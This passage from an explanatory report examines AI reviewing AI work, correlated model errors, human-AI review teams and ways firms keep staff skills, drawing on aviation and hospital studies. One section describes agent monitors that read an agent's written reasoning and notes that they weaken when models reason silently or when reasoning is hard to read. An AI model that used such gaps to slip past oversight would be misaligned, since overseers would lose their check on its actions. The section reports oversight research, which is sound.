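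Larger groups of models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

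These studies used questions with fixed answers, whereas a code reviewer has to find the faults itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The study is small and has a single author.

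Other results on code also suggest that the reviewer's ability matters more than which company made it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), when Claude reviewed programs by OpenAI's Codex, it repaired 26 that had failed and broke 5 that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Codex did well at reviewing its own programs, repairing 21 and breaking 6. Yang and colleagues found that merging three reviews by different models caught 2.5 percentage points more bugs than a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol, while merging three reviews by Sol caught 3.5 points more. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review.

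A model can often recognise faults in its own code when asked. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes 89 pieces of AI-written code that the researchers had mathematically proved to have security holes. When the models reviewed their own code, they recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. Because every piece had a hole, the test doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

Some blind spots remain even when the reviewing models differ. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude caught ordinary programming bugs every time. But when recognising a bug required knowledge of the business, reviewers caught it anywhere from never to every time, even with four models from three families. In one example, a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. Five reviews all missed this error and raised a minor point about sorting.

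The lender's memo had a fault of this kind, and a second AI checker from another company would probably have missed the 400 excluded loans too. With a written rule that every loan must appear in the calculation, even a simple program could have caught the error. When checkers lack information, a firm may gain more by writing down the requirements for the work than by paying for another model.

### People and AI checking together

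Keeping a person alongside the AI doesn't guarantee a better result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

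These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's coding agents, so the average is weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism probably still applies, though, because a person who sees an AI's answer and makes the final decision has to know when to overrule it. Someone who can't tell will reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, and each unnecessary correction does more harm the better the AI is.

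Code review can avoid part of this problem because nobody has to choose between two answers. If either reviewer can hold up a change, the pair catches every bug that either of them finds, but it also raises more false alarms. The 82.1% that Yang and colleagues calculated depends on this arrangement and on people reviewing as carefully as they did before they had the AI's findings.

They may not be able to. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time, because the AI's comments had drawn their attention elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many of the automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. Reviewers might be less distracted if they recorded their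 own view before reading the AI's comments, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. A firm could also ask reviewers to concentrate on matters such as maintainability, where they do better. Neither study tested these arrangements.

### Monitors that look inside a model

AI laboratories also use AI to watch agents while they work, since a review of the finished code may come too late. Most of these monitors read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

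An alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Some of its tools translate this activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on them in production. But in December 2026 the team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The company still needs other safeguards, such as limits on what an agent can do, for cases the monitors miss.

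Looking inside the models doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent either. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false statements when measured by their written answers, and 9.1% when measured by probes of their internal states. The drop came entirely from greater accuracy, and the errors overlapped at least as much as before. A monitor that uses probes can therefore be better than one that reads text and still miss the same things as another probe-based monitor.

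Outsiders may eventually be able to check how well these safeguards work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing measures of how well it oversees its agents' actions. It also plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its systems and data, so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.

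## How can a firm keep its people's skills up?

AI reviewers can miss faults that only someone who knows the business would recognise, so a firm still needs people with that knowledge. The firm can't have them practise every skill, because practice uses up some of the time that AI saves. It therefore has to choose which skills to protect and then check whether people still have them.

### Which skills to keep

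A skill is worth protecting if people need it to spot the AI's errors, to keep working when the AI fails, or to train others. To spot errors, people in the billing team need to understand refunds and rounding, read code, and think of tests that would expose a fault. Remembering the exact form of a command helps little with any of this, so the team can let it fade.

Only some people need to be able to work without AI. If the AI supplier is down for two days, work on an internal dashboard can wait, but a faulty payment system has to be fixed, so the team needs a few people who could repair it by hand. Riva and colleagues suggest choosing which skills to keep by their strategic importance and by how much harm their loss would do when the system fails.

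Staff can help choose which tasks people should keep doing. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 people for a year at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI software to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The software proposes how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and staff review and adjust the plan. In workshops, participants suggested asking which skills they had lost fastest since the software arrived, and wanted a "do-not-automate" list of decisions that people would always make themselves. Some also wanted to keep the tasks they enjoyed and automate the draining ones first. That is reasonable, but a firm should keep these preferences separate from safety requirements, or the list will grow long and managers will stop following it.

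### Why output figures hide a decline

A firm's usual performance figures measure people and AI together. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faults on their own, an AI reviewer catches 70%, and their misses are independent. Together they catch 88%. Two years later the people catch only 40%, but a better AI catches 85%, so together they catch 91%. The firm's figures have improved even though its people now catch a third fewer faults on their own. The firm would notice this decline only when the AI was down, or when a fault was of a kind the AI can't detect.

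*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) calls this "capability masking" but doesn't measure it. The hospital may be an example. Treatment planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better, and one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" But one dosimetrist, a specialist who works out the radiation plan, used to make three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

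This evidence is suggestive at best. Ehsan and colleagues relied mainly on what staff said about themselves. They also asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. The dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but the exercise was informal and the researchers give no times.

### Testing people without AI

To know whether skills are holding up, a firm has to measure what people can do without AI. Seeded errors test reviewers with their usual tools, so this needs a separate test. The registration for the patent-lawyer trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes one approach. Lawyers drafted parts of patents and criticised existing drafts, both with and without AI, and did so again three months later. A software team could give people past changes with known faults and ask them to find and explain each fault. The items should be new each time but equally hard.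 The best time for the first test is before the AI tool arrives, because the firm can't collect that baseline afterwards.

Research on medical skills gives a rough idea of how often to test workers' skills. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, found that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, and keyhole-surgery skills after six to eight months. Skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The results vary on how much skill people lose, and many of the studies tested novices. A firm could start with a test every six months and adjust the interval once it has results.

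As with seeded errors, small tests give noisy results. Suppose 20 reviewers each look for five faults, and the share they catch falls from 60% to 50% in six months. A fall at least that large would happen about 9% of the time even if nobody's skill had changed, so the firm should wait for a second low result before redesigning anyone's job.

Averages can also mislead. In the patent-lawyer trial, lawyers who had used AI scored on average 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others when both groups worked without it, according to The Signal. But the juniors' results diverged, with more good ones and more poor ones. A firm that looked only at the average would miss the juniors who were falling behind. Riva and colleagues nevertheless advise using such tests to monitor the organisation rather than to screen individuals. One compromise is to give people their own results privately and show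 managers only the spread.

### How airlines try to keep manual skills

Airlines have worried about keeping skills up for longer than almost any other industry. In 2009 the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected after an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, leaving the crew to fly by hand. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that the accident report listed the absence of training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes. That finding concerns a skill the crew had not been trained in, so it points to a failure of skill formation, though people often cite the crash as a case of deskilling.

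According to Informa Markets, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said in alerts in 2013 and 2017 that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. In its fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially entire flights, because on average they fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually takeoff and landing. The captain decides when this is sensible, given the weather, traffic and crew fatigue. The FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

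European guidance is more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in normal service. The agency wants airlines to write down the conditions for manual flying in advance and use flight data to check whether it makes flights less precise. Neither document is binding.

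US airlines must train pilots in simulators to handle a stall, an engine failure at takeoff, unreliable airspeed readings and several other situations by hand, and an evaluator judges the result. The FAA warns that pilots know many of these exercises so well that a good performance may be weak evidence of their skill in anything else. It suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with neither automatic thrust nor the display that shows the pilot where to steer. A test for programmers that reused last year's bugs would have the same weakness.

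### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, but only two ever practised with all the main steering aids switched off. The researchers varied how much automation was on and recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

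The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read instruments and handle the controls. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next step, and noticing a failed instrument when the researchers had disabled the warning. Without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. None of the 16 pilots ever practised the older navigation method they had to use.

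A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues found the same division. Trainee pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

Watching automation closely may help to preserve these mental skills. In the 747 experiment, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew with the least help. Those whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse at the mental tasks. The experiment had 16 volunteers and no earlier test of the same people, so this is only an association. But it fits what the hospital's staff said about approving plans too quickly, and it suggests that a reviewer who works through an AI's reasoning keeps more skill than one who glances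 at the result.

It is harder to tell whether the regulators' encouragement has worked. The US Transportation Department's inspector general once found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots fly manually, according to AviTrader's *Report reveals FAA currently failing to ensure manual flying skills*. EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) ranks aircraft upset, such as an extreme and unintended bank, as the highest-risk area for commercial air transport, and lists degraded manual flying skills among the influences. A survey described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* found manual skills fading even among experienced instructors, and attributed this partly to pilots' fear that imprecise flying would be flagged in the airline's data. The monitoring that EASA recommends could therefore discourage the practice it is meant to make safe, unless airlines promise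 not to use the data against pilots. A firm that tests its reviewers faces the same difficulty.

### Where the comparison with pilots fails

Most office work has no equivalent of a flight simulator. A software team can come fairly close by replaying an old change with a known bug, but nobody can replay a client relationship or a negotiation. Pilots also have clear standards, such as staying within 10 knots of a target speed, whereas two law partners may disagree about whether a contract review was any good.

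Most office workers don't need a licence, so a consultancy can cancel a practice day whenever a client is in a hurry, whereas an airline can't legally skip the required manoeuvres even when it is busy. Surgeons are closer to pilots in this respect, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgical training copy aviation by preserving the ability to work without AI and testing it periodically. This proposal has not yet been shown to work in practice.

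In one respect, the problem is worse in offices than the comparison with pilots suggests. Pilots best retained their physical skills, which reviewers of code or contracts hardly use. Reviewing depends mostly on remembering how things should work and noticing what is abnormal, and skills of this kind faded within four months in the 1971 experiment.

### Practice for experienced staff

Some of the hospital's staff had already found ways to practise. One made at least one treatment plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet is easy to run and gives immediate feedback, but it trains people to predict the AI, which helps only when the AI is right. A third did a weekly session by hand and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI.

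These were individual habits, and staff wanted the hospital to adopt something similar for everyone. They asked for monthly planning drills without AI, and for part of the time saved to go to manual practice and peer review. They also wanted unusually quick approval of a borderline plan to trigger a review without AI, and a way to overrule the software without being penalised. Managers would have to grant protected hours and real authority, and accept that some records stay out of performance reviews. An early version of such a record showed clinicians, but not management, who had changed a plan and why.

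Managers had reasons to resist. One said the board wanted a 20% jump in productivity, and another answered the request for practice time with "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster". Staff also had their own interests. Several said openly that records of the AI's mistakes would help prove that the hospital still needed them, and one team used such records to fight a staff cut. Their requests may still be right, but a manager could reasonably ask for a skills test before paying for monthly drills. The study did not measure the proposals' effect on anyone's skill, though the 17 people in its final workshops were asked whether the proposals seemed useful.

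Ten of those 17 worked in software. They imagined a team whose AI had written a tax calculation that rounded pennies incorrectly but still passed its tests. They proposed reserving critical financial code for people, having two people review any AI change that nobody had edited, and rewriting one tax rule from scratch each month. The monthly rewrite is the easiest part to copy. Reserving all financial code for people would give up much of the gain from AI.

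The faster the AI is, the more time a worker adds to the week by doing a case by hand for practice. Suppose a specialist handles ten cases a week, each of which takes four hours by hand, and AI cuts the working time by 15%. The week's cases then take 34 hours instead of 40, and doing one of them by hand adds only 36 minutes. If the AI makes each case eight times as fast, the ten cases take five hours, and doing one by hand adds three and a half. The practice uses a tenth of the time saved in both weeks, but in the second it lengthens the remaining work by 70%, which looks excessive to anyone who has already filled the free hours with more cases. A firm that wants its specialists to practise should therefore reserve the time when it introduces the tool.

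Firms can rotate work so that more people get practice. The FAA notes that on long flights with extra crew, some pilots rarely sit at the controls, and it asks airlines to give them regular turns. A software team has the same problem if one senior engineer handles every difficult fault. Letting a different person lead each investigation, with the senior engineer on hand, is somewhat slower but leaves more people able to diagnose such faults.

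### How juniors can learn while using AI

Riva and colleagues suggest that people still building a skill attempt a task without AI before getting its help. A junior developer, for example, would write down the likely cause of a bug and try a repair before asking the AI. The attempt reveals what the junior doesn't understand, which makes the AI's answer more useful. Riva and colleagues present this as a proposal to test, and add that the rule may only slow down people who are already competent.

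The law-student trial, in which early users of AI later did better when working without it, is a reason for caution about the attempt-first rule. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog, its roughly 100 second- and third-year students used AI either from the start of their work or only as a final editor. The result suggests that keeping AI until the end is a poor way to apply the rule. It doesn't refute the rule itself, because the trial did not compare students who tried alone and then got full help with students who had help throughout. The students also had at least a year of legal training, which is compatible with the advice in Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, where researchers recommended banning or sharply limiting AI for first-year law students and training them to use it afterwards.

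Juniors can also ask the AI to explain its answers, as the best-scoring AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial did. A supervisor can then ask the junior to explain the change without the AI. After five minutes of questions, such as what would happen to a cancelled order, the supervisor can usually tell whether the junior understands the code or has only read a summary of it.

A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that at some law firms AI now drafts the memos that junior associates used to spend days researching and writing, and associates check the drafts. The associates are still responsible for the accuracy of every citation. This gives them plenty of practice in review but takes away the tasks that used to teach them what to look for. Cline (2026) argues in *Who learns to think like a lawyer* that lawyers build expertise by drafting, by following connections during research, and by learning how confident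 to be when the answer is uncertain, and that AI disrupts all three.

Reviewing AI drafts with a senior could restore some of that. Both would read the same draft, list its faults separately, then compare. The junior learns what they missed and why it matters, and the senior has to explain judgements they normally leave unspoken. The hospital's staff described a similar effect, saying that once they could see why colleagues had overruled the software, they learned where it usually failed and followed it less blindly. Seniors' time is already scarce, so a firm might reserve this method for one or two instructive cases a week.

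Employers have said more publicly about teaching staff to use AI safely than about maintaining their ability to work without it. Sullivan & Cromwell has compulsory AI training, and Amazon trained staff after the Cost Explorer outage, but neither has reported a measured effect on skills. A firm that wants to copy a proven programme for juniors therefore has little evidence to guide it.

### Who pays for the training

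A firm can lose money by training people even when the training is worth more than it costs, because much of the gain goes to the worker in higher pay. Suppose two years of training cost a firm $200,000 in a junior's pay and senior colleagues' time, and the junior does routine work worth $180,000 in that time, for a net cost of $20,000. For the next five years the trained worker produces $30,000 a year more than an untrained one, or $150,000 in all. Rival firms would pay for that skill, so the employer has to raise the worker's pay by $20,000 a year to keep them. The employer keeps the other $10,000 a year, or $50,000 in all, so in this case it still comes out $30,000 ahead.

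Now suppose an agent can do the same routine work so cheaply that the junior's share of it is worth only $80,000. The net cost of training rises to $120,000. Training still creates $150,000 of value, but the firm's part of that is $50,000, so it loses $70,000 on each junior even if none of them leave, and more if some do. In this example, the skill is as valuable as before, but AI has reduced the value of the routine work that used to pay for learning it.

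Some firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Guy Lichtinger summarises his research with a co-author, which found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. This comparison makes a general downturn a less likely explanation, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

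A firm keeps more of the benefit of training when workers can't easily use the skill elsewhere. Knowing how the firm's own invoicing system fits together is worth little to a competitor, so the firm has more reason to teach that than general programming. It may also train people as insurance against automation failures. Ehsan and colleagues argue that staff who keep their skills in practice protect revenue when automation fails, and cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes because of its trading software. The example shows that such failures can be ruinous, but it doesn't show that better-practised staff would have stopped this one in time.

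Trainees could bear some of the cost by accepting lower pay, since they gain most from the training. In the example, a junior would need to give up at least $70,000 over two years for the firm to break even, which few people without savings could afford. Clients might pay for a junior to sit in on their work, but only if they expect to need experienced people from the same firm later. A government or an industry body could charge every firm a levy and return the money to those that train, so that firms that poach trained staff instead of training their own still contribute. It would be difficult to confirm that the training builds skill and isn't an ordinary job under another name, but one way is to test trainees without AI at the end.

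Professional bodies could also make supervised practice without AI a condition of qualifying. Firms would still pay for it, but none could undercut the others by skipping it. Compulsory simulator training works this way for airlines. This approach suits law, medicine and accountancy, where people need a qualification to practise. No professional body can require this of software developers, so the cost will probably fall on employers that expect to need skilled reviewers in ten years.
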